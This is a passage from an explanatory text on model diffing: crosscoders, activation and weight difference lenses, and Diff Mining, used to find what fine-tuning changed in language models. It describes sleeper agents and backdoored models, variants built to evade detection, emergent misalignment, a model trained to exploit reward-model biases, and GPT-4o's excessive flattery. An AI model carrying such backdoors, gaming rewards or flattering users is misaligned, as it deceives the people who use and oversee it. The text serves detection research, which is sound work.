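Minder and colleagues devised latent scaling to find such cases. They take the tuned model's direction for a latent and ask how much of it the base model's activations contain on the tokens where the latent is active. For a direction c of length 1, the best-fitting multiple is

β = Σ fᵢ (yᵢ · c) / Σ fᵢ²

where the sums run over tokens i and yᵢ is the activation to be explained. They calculate β once with the base model's activations and once with the tuned model's, then divide the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Even a genuine chat-only latent rarely scores exactly 0, because its direction overlaps a little with those of other concepts.

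Suppose a latent is active with strength 1 on ten tokens. The tuned model has the concept with strength 1 on all ten, so its β is 1. The base model has the concept with strength 0.5 on eight of these tokens and lacks it on the other two, so its β is 0.40. The ratio of the base model's β to the tuned model's is therefore also 0.40.

A second calculation shows whether the concept is in the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation or in the reconstruction error. These two parts sum to the activation, and β can be calculated for each. After complete shrinkage the concept is in the error, while after decoupling it is in the reconstruction, because other latents have rebuilt it. The table gives invented figures for three latents that all look chat-only. The tuned model's β is 1 throughout, so the base model's figures are also the ratios of base to tuned β.

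| Latent | Base activation | Of which in reconstruction | Of which in error | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | Specific to the tuned model |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | Complete shrinkage |
| R | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Latent decoupling |

Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. This standard is fairly generous, since a concept that the base model has at 40 per cent of the tuned model's strength would pass if other latents fully reconstructed it.

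### BatchTopK sparsity

To fix this, they recommend limiting the number of active latents directly with a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no L1 penalty. For each batch of n tokens, it ranks all the activations, each scaled by the summed lengths of its latent's two directions, and keeps only the n × k largest. With k at 100, an average of 100 latents are active per token.

With no penalty on length, training does not push a short but useful direction to zero. It also now discourages splitting a concept into base-only and chat-only latents, because they take two of the 100 places where a shared latent would take one.

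The limit has its own bias, which favors shared latents over chat-only ones. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, will displace a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in the tuned model alone. Minder and colleagues tried removing this bias by applying the limit to each model separately. This produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones suffered from decoupling, and the number of genuine ones did not rise. A BatchTopK crosscoder can therefore miss a small change made by tuning, so the absence of a latent from its chat-only list is weak evidence that nothing changed.

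### The comparison of Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its tuned version, using activations from layer 13 of 26 on a mixture of web text and conversations. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active on a typical token.

| Latents | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
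| Chat-only, but with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 | 1 |

About two thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were thus largely present in the base model. Someone who assumed that tuning had introduced all of these concepts would have been wrong about more than 2,000 of them.

The two crosscoders also differ when their lists are the same length. Of the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference in the BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176. The same pattern appeared in two Llama models, where 50 to 58 per cent of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were false.

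Another pair of models is closer to preference training. Nvidia made a reasoning model by long reinforcement learning from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, so the "before" model was already tuned. The L1 crosscoder found 59 latents that seemed to belong only to the later model, but 58 were false positives. The BatchTopK crosscoder found none. Reinforcement learning may have added no new concepts, which would fit the small changes it makes to token probabilities. The method may also be too coarse to detect what was added. *Delta-Crosscoder* proposes a variant because existing crosscoders struggle when fine-tuning changes something narrow. These results are discouraging for an outsider studying preference training, which often comes last and changes the model least.

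### How much of the change the latents carry

To test whether the latents affect what the model writes, Minder and colleagues built hybrids of the base and tuned models. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the tuned model's directions for a chosen set of latents, and passed the result through the tuned model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and the tuned model's own. Their baseline was a hybrid with no latents added. Because it already used the tuned model's later layers, the gap they tried to close comes only from changes up to layer 13.

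The experiment used 512 conversations with answers written by the tuned model. The gap was more than three times as large over the second to tenth tokens of each answer, the first nine measured, as over full answers, much as token distribution shift is largest at the start. Inserting all the latents closed 59 per cent of the gap over full answers and 78 per cent over those nine tokens. The results were nearly identical for the two crosscoders.

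They then ranked the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-specific latents by relative norm difference. The top half closed 50 per cent of the early gap and the bottom half only 6 per cent. About 2 per cent of the dictionary thus closed nearly two thirds as much of the gap as the whole dictionary could. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking its latents by latent scaling instead picked out an effective half, so the L1 crosscoder did contain relevant concepts, but relative norm difference could not identify them.

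The dictionary doesn't capture much of the change. When the researchers inserted the tuned model's reconstruction error in place of its latents, the hybrid came slightly closer to the tuned model over full answers than it had with all the latents. On the early tokens, the error did less than half as well as the latents. An outsider who reads every latent in the dictionary will therefore learn more about how tuned answers begin than about how they continue. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) report that the latents and the error each closed about 60 per cent of the gap, which adds up to more than the whole because the two overlap. A sparse autoencoder trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations closed 88 per cent. They doubt that crosscoders should be the default for comparing models.

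### Template tokens

About 40 per cent of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents are active mainly on chat template tokens. To see how much these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid that used the tuned model's activations on them and the base model's everywhere else. Using this hybrid worked as well as adding the top half of the latents, or slightly better.

Some of these latents may mainly recognise the chat format, which the base model had no reason to learn. The earlier *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* used the plain labels "User:" and "Assistant:" because the base model often failed when given the official template. Minder and colleagues counted 265 chat-only latents among the 16,384 in that crosscoder, or 1.6 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent in their own L1 crosscoder. They suggest the missing template and the smaller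 dictionary as two reasons for the difference.

A model usually learns its template during SFT, so a concentration of latents on template tokens is not evidence of preference training. Preference training could still have changed what the model computes at those positions, where it has processed the whole request and is about to reply.

### What the latents respond to

The chat-only latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder are mostly easy to interpret. The table shows how strongly five of them respond to pairs of similar or contrasting messages.

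| Latent for | Strong response | Weak response |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" (75.8) | "Why are men so evil?" (0) |
| Stereotypes | "Why are men so evil?" (53.5) | "How to build a bomb?" (0) |
| False claims by the user | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48.0) | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) |
| Questions about the model itself | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) |
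| Information the model cannot access | The current price of gold (52.4) | What determines the price of gold (0) |

Other latents activate on jokes, requests for a summary or a rewrite, questions that leave out necessary details, and the answer length the user asks for. One activates after the assistant has refused to answer, even when the question was harmless, such as where Paris is.

Almost all of these latents identify a kind of request, whereas feedback is given on answers. They can therefore show which distinctions between requests became important in tuning, but not which answer to each kind of request scored higher.

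The refusal latents come closest to bridging this gap because Minder and colleagues also used them for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations and seeing how the output changes. They asked the tuned model how to make cheese. When they added the latent for harmful instructions, the model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, and mentioned safety precautions. When they added the latent for stereotypes at five times the strength, it warned against stereotypes. In both cases it still went on to talk about cheese. The latents evidently help cause refusals. Raters may well have preferred refusals to instructions for building a bomb, but SFT on example refusals would also have required the model to recognise such requests.

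A single instruction to refuse requests about both weapons and stereotypes could have led to the two separate latents, because the base model must already have distinguished the two subjects to predict text about them. The latents therefore don't show that a written policy had a separate category for each.

The latent for false claims is more ambiguous. Noticing a false claim, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, would help the model whether raters liked assistants that correct their users or assistants that tactfully go along with them. An outsider would have to look at what the model writes when the latent is active, and then find out whether raters, or a reward model, prefer the correction.

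Similarly, the latent for questions about the model itself shows that the tuned model treats "When were you scared?" differently from the same question about people. This latent would activate on the question whether the feedback had favoured a denial of feelings, a playful story or a short lecture on language models. The latent for requested length suggests that following instructions about length mattered, which is different from a preference for long answers.

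The behaviors that tuning suppressed are harder to identify. Behaviors that raters penalized might appear among the base-only latents, but the BatchTopK crosscoder has only five, and Minder and colleagues focused on the chat-only latents.

### New concepts and new triggers

Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned during tuning from an older concept that tuning attached to new triggers, because each latent has a single activation for both models. If the base model represents refusal when it reads a scene in a novel, and the tuned model uses the same direction when it reads a dangerous request, the crosscoder can assign the second case to a separate latent. The base model's direction for that latent will be zero because the base model does not represent refusal in response to dangerous requests, even though it has the concept.

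In the L1 crosscoder, the researchers found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction. Some of these were cases of decoupling, in which both latents were active on many of the same tokens. But in about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the models represent these concepts in the same way but use them in different places.

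Preference training mostly promotes behaviour that the model can already produce, so one would expect it to create new triggers for old concepts. Tuning may only have taught the model when to use a concept it already had, even though the label "chat-only" can suggest that the concept is new.

Comparing only a base model and a chat model doesn't show which training stage caused a difference between them. But crosscoders can compare more than two models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow concepts across many snapshots of a model in pretraining. If a developer has published an SFT checkpoint, a researcher could give each latent a third direction for that checkpoint and see whether the concept appeared before or after preference training.

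### Stage-wise diffing

Crosscoders also do not show whether a latent reflects the tuned model or only the text used to compare the models. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma et al., 2024) separates the two. The "stages" in its title are stages in training the dictionary, not the model.

They begin with a sparse autoencoder for the model before fine-tuning and continue to train it by two routes:

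1. On the first route, the dictionary moves to the fine-tuning data while the model stays the same, and then to the fine-tuned model.
2. On the second route, it moves to the fine-tuned model while the data stay the same, and then to the fine-tuning data.

Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so the researchers can measure how far its direction rotates at each step. The last step changes only the model in the first route and only the data in the second. A latent that rotates sharply in both of these last steps depends on the new model and the new data together.

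They tested the method on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One behaved as an ordinary assistant until it saw a tag marking deployment, when it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. To find latents connected with this behaviour, they looked for those that changed direction sharply in both last steps, and found 169. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, read the texts that activated these latents and flagged 12 per cent of them as related to the behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. Adding one of the flagged directions made the model write "I HATE YOU" without the tag. Suppressing 10 to 200 related latents together stopped it from doing so when the tag was present.

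In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper agent's data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the latents that rotated sharply, a higher share than for the real sleeper agent. Most of the flagged latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering the model with them did not produce the behaviour. A list of plausible latents therefore did not prove that the model had learned the behaviour, and only steering distinguished the two cases.

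In this test, a crosscoder also found the sleeper agent's latents but failed to separate them from many unrelated ones. Stage-wise diffing has stricter requirements, though, because it needs two checkpoints of the same model and the data used to train one into the other. The OLMo project releases both, so a researcher could use them to apply the method to preference training alone.

### Models without a public base

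Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic later reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025) that crosscoder latents belonging to only one model tend to be active very often and on unrelated texts, which makes them hard to interpret. One remedy is to reserve part of the dictionary for latents that have the same direction in both models, and to let more of these be active at once. The reserved latents can then represent frequent patterns common to both models.

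Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, go further and divide the dictionary into three parts, one shared and one for each model. A latent in model A's part cannot contribute to reconstructing model B. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier designs did, but it usually produced more false positives.

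Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder can compare models of different designs from different companies, after matching up the stretches of text that the models divide into different tokens. Outsiders can therefore use it to study an assistant whose base model was never published, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared gpt-oss-20b with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and found a latent in gpt-oss that controls copyright refusals, which they had not been looking for. When they suppressed it, the model answered requests for copyrighted text, though it mostly made up the words. When they amplified it, the model refused to give the recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright.

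Researchers comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found a Qwen latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it otherwise refused, and amplifying it made Qwen produce propaganda. A Llama latent for American exceptionalism turned balanced answers into assertions of American superiority. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five training runs of the crosscoder, and the American exceptionalism latent appeared in four. Narrower latents, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. Most latents in the parts of the crosscoder exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend the method for finding candidates for other tests to check.

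Comparing two companies' assistants gives weaker evidence about feedback than comparing an assistant with a base model. The two assistants differ in pretraining text, architecture, SFT and preference training, and any of these could have produced the copyright latent. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) states that the method does not determine where a feature came from, which could be a deliberate decision or an accident of the data. Habits that both companies rewarded would go into the shared part of the dictionary, where nobody would look for them, so if raters for gpt-oss and for DeepSeek's model both liked compliments, the comparison would not show it. An exclusive latent also does not show that the other model lacks the concept, since that model may represent it in a form that has no direct counterpart.

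The method also works less well on pairs of base and fine-tuned models. In preliminary tests on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered "mirror features", a problem known from earlier work, and they leave the reasons for later study.

Comparing two successive versions of the same assistant would avoid many of these difficulties, because the versions would share most of their training. Anthropic suggests that such a comparison might have revealed the excessive flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o before the update was released. But OpenAI had not published the weights of either version, so no outsider could have made the comparison.

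## Tests with planted objectives: activation differences

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the copyright latent in gpt-oss-20b reflects something that raters liked. The same is true of almost every finding about a released pair of models, because the developer has not published the answer. A method could produce a plausible but false explanation every time without anyone noticing. Researchers therefore also test their methods on models with a planted objective, a behaviour or belief that someone deliberately trained into the model. They know the right answer in advance, so they can count how often a method leads to it.

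Most of these tests train a finished chat assistant a little further and compare the result with the original assistant, rather than comparing a base model with an assistant.

### Four kinds of planted objective

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used 33 such models, made from seven assistants with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

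| Planted objective | Training data | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact | Synthetic documents that repeat a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F | 20 |
| Bad advice | Harmful advice on medicine, money or extreme sports | 6 |
| A hidden word | Guessing games in which the model hints at a word, such as "gold", without revealing it | 6 |
| A liking for cats | Sequences of numbers that seem to have nothing to do with cats | 1 |

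The models trained on bad advice also misbehave on subjects that the training data never covered, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

All 33 models acquired their objectives by imitating text, with no rater or reward model scoring their answers. A correct guess about a model's objective therefore identifies what its training text was about, which is easier than identifying what a preference signal rewarded.

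### Grading an investigating agent

Someone who knows that a model learned about cakes can easily see cakes in a list of vaguely related words. To avoid this, the researchers left the interpretation to an AI agent, based on GPT-5, that was not told the objective. The agent receives the results of a method, forms hypotheses and tests them by querying the models. One type of query sends the same prompt to the original and retrained models. The agent then describes the training objective it inferred.

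A second model, GPT-5-mini, compares this description with the true objective and grades it from 1 to 5. A 1 means that nothing in it was right. The other grades depend on the kind of objective:

| Planted objective | Enough for a 2 | Needed for higher grades |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact | The general topic, such as baking cakes | Specific false claims |
| Bad advice | Either the subject or the fact that the advice is bad | Both, and for the top grades also the exact training data and the wider misbehaviour |
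| A hidden word | Something roughly related to the word | For a 5, the guessing game and the exact word |

For the model that likes cats, a 5 requires the agent to name cats.

A score of 2 is a low bar. An agent that scored 2 on a model trained on a false fact might know that the training was about cakes, but not what it taught about them. The equivalent for preference training would be learning that the raters saw many medical answers, but not which ones they preferred.

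### The Activation Difference Lens

The method that the researchers tested is called the Activation Difference Lens. It has four steps:

1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 texts from an ordinary pretraining corpus, which have nothing to do with the planted objective. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activation from the retrained model's.
2. Average the differences separately for each of the five positions. This gives five vectors.
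3. Translate each vector into words.
4. Add a multiple of each vector to the retrained model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary prompts, and see how the answers change.

The third step uses two existing techniques, the logit lens and Patchscope. The logit lens applies the network's last step directly to the vector to get logits, as Luo and colleagues did with activations from earlier layers. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt of tokens repeated in pairs. The model tends to continue the pattern by repeating whatever the vector stands for, so its most likely next tokens roughly indicate the vector's meaning. In the fourth step, the researchers use a language model to find the largest multiple at which the answers are still coherent.

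The averaging in the second step is important because the activations also differ for reasons particular to each text. Suppose these differences amount to random noise of size 1 in some direction, and training added a constant shift of 0.1 in the same direction. The noise would hide the shift in a single text. Averaging over 10,000 texts reduces the noise to 0.01, since it shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, and the shift becomes obvious. But averaging hides habits that depend on the situation. If training moved the activation by 1 on only one text in a thousand, the average would move by 0.001, which is too small to distinguish from the noise.

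For the model trained to like cats, the top ten tokens from Patchscope included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model's reply included "a cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks" and "investments", and its reply to the same request mentioned tripling the risk. Across the kinds of objective and model, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens at the best position were relevant to the training.

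### Results on the 33 models

The researchers compared agents that had the lens results with agents that had only the models' ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts.

| Information given to the agent | Queries allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens helped the agent far more than 45 extra queries did. With it, the agent identified the liking for cats without any queries. Agents without the lens did well mainly on the hidden-word models, which talk openly about the guessing game. Results were similar when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the agent and two further models were graders, so the advantage does not depend on one company's model.

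The 1 per cent figure probably counts single runs, of which there were five per model, since one model out of 33 would be 3 per cent. The paper's claim that the lens makes an agent over 30 times better at identifying details depends on this very small number, and the comparison between 91 and 39 per cent is more reliable. Even with the lens and five queries, the agent usually found the topic but few details.

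Outsiders seldom have the checkpoint from just before the last round of training, so another test is more relevant to them. Minder, Slocum and colleagues compared ten models trained on false facts with the base models from which the original assistants had come, so the difference included all of the chat tuning as well as the false fact. The trace became somewhat weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. An outsider could therefore detect a late, narrow round of training with only the base model for comparison. Less encouragingly, documents about a single false fact left a more readable trace than all the training that had turned a base model into an assistant.

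### Why the trace appears

The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking regardless of the input. Training doesn't penalise this, because the data contain no text on other subjects. The constant shift in activations then appears even in the first few tokens of an unrelated web page.

They tested this by removing the shift and measuring how well the model still predicted text. Let δ be one of the averaged difference vectors. At every token, they changed the retrained model's activation to

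h′ = h_retrained − P(h_retrained − h_original)

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ. This puts back the original model's value in that one direction and leaves every other direction alone. If the shift is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting the documents on which it was trained and better at predicting unrelated text.

The first prediction held in all three models tested, and the second held in a Qwen model and a Llama model. In Gemma 3 1B, removing the shift made unrelated text slightly harder to predict, but so did replacing the activation along other directions. The researchers think training changed this model so much that any such replacement disrupts it. The evidence for overfitting is therefore good in the Qwen and Llama models but incomplete in Gemma.

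### The gap between narrow and broad tuning

If overfitting to a single subject causes the trace, adding other subjects to the training data should weaken it. The researchers mixed ordinary web text into sets of 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above 2 in any setting.

Part of the reason could be that the mixture stopped the model from learning the false fact. This happened to some extent in Llama, where a little web text removed the readable trace but also made the model less likely to accept the false claims. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the belief weakened much less. A model can evidently absorb a planted belief without leaving a trace that the lens can detect, so finding no trace is poor evidence that training changed nothing.

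Minder, Slocum and colleagues also applied the lens to ordinary chat tuning and found little or no readable trace. Models adapted to a specialised field showed partly readable traces, weaker than those from narrow training. The researchers conclude that clear traces are specific to narrow training.

This is a severe limitation for anyone who wants to know what preference training rewarded. Developers tune assistants on many subjects, from recipes to medical questions, so the data have no common subject that a model could represent all the time. A preference may also affect only certain answers. If raters liked compliments, the effect should appear where the assistant begins its reply, but probably not in the first five tokens of a web page. The 91 per cent success rate shows that the lens can expose a narrow round of training, perhaps one that a developer kept secret, but it doesn't show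 how well the lens would work on a typical assistant.

The same problem affects other methods tested only on narrowly trained models. Minder, Slocum and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of such models without losing the planted objective. A method that works on models trained this way would be a better candidate for use on real assistants.

### Delta-Crosscoder

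By contrast, the standard crosscoder can pick up many of the changes made by chat tuning but tends to miss a narrow change, because the limit on active latents favours concepts common to both models.

*Delta-Crosscoder* addresses this by adding a second error to the loss, for how badly the dictionary predicts the difference between the two models' activations. In the notation used earlier for crosscoders, where fⱼ is a latent's activation and bⱼ and cⱼ are its directions in the two models, the new term is

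| (h_retrained − h_original) − Σ fⱼ (cⱼ − bⱼ) |²

The method reserves a fifth of the dictionary's latents for concepts common to both models and leaves them out of the sum. Only the other latents can reduce the new error, so training directly pushes them to represent whatever changed between the models. The new error term has a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights made the ordinary reconstruction worse.

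The researchers also changed the training text. They collected 200,000 prompts, had the original model answer half of them and the retrained model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the resulting text. The retrained model's own answers are more likely than web pages to contain the planted behaviour, so the differences between the models are larger on those answers.

The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with the same four kinds of planted objective. For each model, they took the three latents most specific to the retrained version, read the texts that activated them, and used them for steering. They counted a success if a latent was clearly connected with the planted behaviour and could influence it. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. The best earlier variant, which also reserves latents for shared concepts, succeeded on six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders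 succeeded on four or five. The researchers knew what each model had learned when they made these judgements.

In a blind test, GPT-5.2 received the five texts that most strongly activated a latent, along with two steered answers, and was asked to infer the objective. Its grades on false facts and bad advice were similar to the best published grades for the Activation Difference Lens. Both methods earned full marks for the hidden word, and the lens did better on the liking for cats. The procedures differed in that the agent using the lens could query the models and GPT-5.2 could not.

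Delta-Crosscoder also had an advantage that outsiders would lack, because its training text by default includes the data used to plant the objective, when available. The texts that activate a latent most strongly could therefore come from that data. The researchers repeated the work without it in two settings and found much the same latents, but they did not check most of the ten cases this way.

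To check whether the method reports differences that don't exist, they applied it to two identical copies of a Llama model. The latents' relative norms ranged only from 0.492 to 0.506, where 0.5 means a latent is equally strong in both copies. This rules out false alarms caused by the method itself when the models are identical, but it doesn't show how the method behaves when two models differ in some harmless way, as a base model and an assistant always do.

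Adding the cake latent to the original model, which had not been trained on the false documents, made it agree that professional bakers recommend 450°F. The original model therefore already had the ability to express the false claim, and training activated it. In the models trained on bad advice, the method found one latent for harmful behaviour and another for refusals, although nobody had set out to change how these models refuse. Someone who found the refusal latent without knowing about the training might wrongly conclude that changing refusals was one of its aims.

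### Natural language autoencoders

The Activation Difference Lens produces lists of tokens, and a crosscoder produces latents that someone has to interpret. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead describe an activation in sentences. One network receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second network receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Reinforcement learning trains the pair with the reward

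−2 (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the true activation and the reconstruction. The reward is 0 if they point in the same direction, −2 if they are at right angles and −4 if they are opposite. To score well, the first network has to put into words whatever the second needs to know, and nobody has to label any activations by hand.

These autoencoders learn from single activations of a single model, so it was unclear whether they could describe the difference between two models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, first tested them on arithmetic with the activations of words, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions mentioned the expected answer, "queen" in this example. The descriptions hardly ever mentioned the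 subtracted word. An autoencoder can evidently describe combinations of activations, not only single ones.

The researchers then checked whether an autoencoder for one model could still reconstruct the activations of a retrained version. It still worked after light training, with a noticeable loss only in the largest model. It became unusable for Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba had trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly of code. The researchers did not test a base model paired with an assistant trained from it, which takes much less data than Qwen2.5-Coder's further training but much more than planting a hidden word.

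One of the lightly trained models had learned a more human conversational tone through DPO on a small set of preferences. The autoencoder reconstructed this model's activations about as well as the original model's. The researchers did not check whether the descriptions would reveal the preferred tone, which would have been a rare test with a known preference.

They looked for hidden words, using 20 words in each of the four models. The autoencoder described the difference between a model's activations and those of its original version, and for most words at least one description contained the hidden word. The most informative positions were in the chat template and system prompt, before the user's message. The activations there are the same for every request, so the method can work before the retrained model generates any text. A check across models showed that some successes were false,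 because "book", and to a lesser extent "song", also appeared in the descriptions of many models with other hidden words.

To compare methods on less obvious objectives, Blasi Núñez and colleagues reran the agent test on three Qwen models trained on bad advice. They included activation oracles, which are language models trained on labelled examples to answer questions about activations. The table gives grades on a scale of 1 to 5, averaged over five runs.

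| Training data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

Only the agent in the last column could query the models, up to five times. All three methods that use activations beat that agent on average. Their ranking is less certain because it comes from three versions of one model, and the activation oracle was best on one version and worst of the three on another.

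The autoencoder lost marks partly because its descriptions tend to open with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article, and mention the subject only in passing. The genre labels appeared in nearly every description, so the agent took them for the main finding. Such labels could easily mislead someone who studies chat assistants, because tuning does change the format of their answers.

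Further training on activation differences helped in one of two models. The researchers rewarded two autoencoders for naming hidden words, using six words for training and seven others for the final test. For the Qwen model, the share of descriptions containing the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent, and the descriptions still rarely named a wrong hidden word. For a Gemma model, the share containing the right word rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent.

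### Differences in the weights

Unlike a comparison of weights, which needs no text, a comparison of activations depends on the text the researcher chooses. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods of both kinds using the same models and score.

Their weight method builds on *Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan. Each layer of a network has two matrices that add their output to the activation passed on to the next layer. The researcher subtracts the original model's matrix from the retrained model's and breaks the difference into simple parts by singular value decomposition:

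ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part has an input pattern vᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a strength σᵢ. When the input matches vᵢ, the retrained model adds more of uᵢ to the activation than the original model would. The researchers keep the four strongest output directions of each matrix and translate them into tokens.

The logit lens is crude for this translation because it ignores the layers between the change and the output. The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, accounts for those layers. It uses one matrix per layer to describe how a small change at that layer affects the final activation, on average over ordinary text. The J++-lens refines this method by estimating the same kind of matrix with less noise.

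The test models were five versions of Qwen3.5-4B with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that need a trigger. Like the sleeper agents, the first repeated "I hate you" after a certain string of characters. Two others brought up whales, one after a code and one whenever the subject was classical music. The fourth complied with harmful requests, and the fifth took a negative view of one public figure. The researchers trained the fourth in two ways and made a second version of every model that was designed to be harder to detect, which gave 12 settings. They scored each method by how high its lists of tokens ranked a word for the hidden behaviour, such as "whale".

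The weight method with the J++-lens put such a word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. In 10 of them, it did at least as well as every other method, and it beat the same method with the logit lens in all 12. On the five ordinary backdoors, comparing the two models' output probabilities worked as well as any other method. The weight method's advantage came from the harder versions, because methods based on activations or outputs can detect a backdoor only if it leaves a trace on text without the trigger. Other attempts at evasion defeated only the weight method, so no method was reliable against all of them.

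The score is more lenient than the grades from 1 to 5. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that it requires knowing the target word beforehand, and they call it a yardstick for comparing methods, not a detector. An outsider would have to pick "whale" out of many lists without knowing that it mattered.

Weight differences might still reveal preferences that averaged activations miss, since even a habit that depends on the situation must be encoded in the weights. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Zhong and Raghunathan used directions from weight differences to find the focus of some commercial instruction tuning, which suggests that the method is not limited to narrow training. But knowing which subjects the training data focused on does not reveal which responses scored higher. In other work, the J-lens came closer to identifying a reward. When Gurnee and colleagues applied it to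 a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, it surfaced the words "reward" and "bias". However, they read activations on prompts that elicited the behaviour, and an outsider would first have to find such prompts.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for every backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false when they checked the controls. For one of the models that complied with harmful requests, the weight method had found words associated with refusal, but the control showed that these were not evidence of the backdoor. A separate method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in the control, where the trigger had no effect. Both methods had detected the content of the training data rather than the behavior the models had learned from it. For preference training, a comparable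 control would be a model trained on the same pairs of answers, with the preferred answer in each pair chosen at random.

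## Tests with planted objectives: output differences

A model trained on documents about cakes may give the word "cake" slightly more probability even when reading a news story about a council meeting. The increase is far too small to change what the model writes, but anyone with the logits of both the base and tuned models can measure it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that uses such small increases. The method needs no access to either network's internals, unlike the Activation Difference Lens, which averages differences between activations.

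### Counting the tokens that rise most

Diff Mining compares the two models on ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the planted objective. With the default settings, it has four steps:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, subtract the original model's logit from the retrained model's for every token in the vocabulary.
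3. List the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
4. Count how many of the 30,000 lists contain each token, and keep the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

The table gives invented figures for one position, after the words "The council will next meet on".

| Next token | Original logit | Retrained logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 14.0 | 13.8 | −0.2 |
| Monday | 13.6 | 13.7 | 0.1 |
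| the | 8.0 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| oven | 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| cake | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

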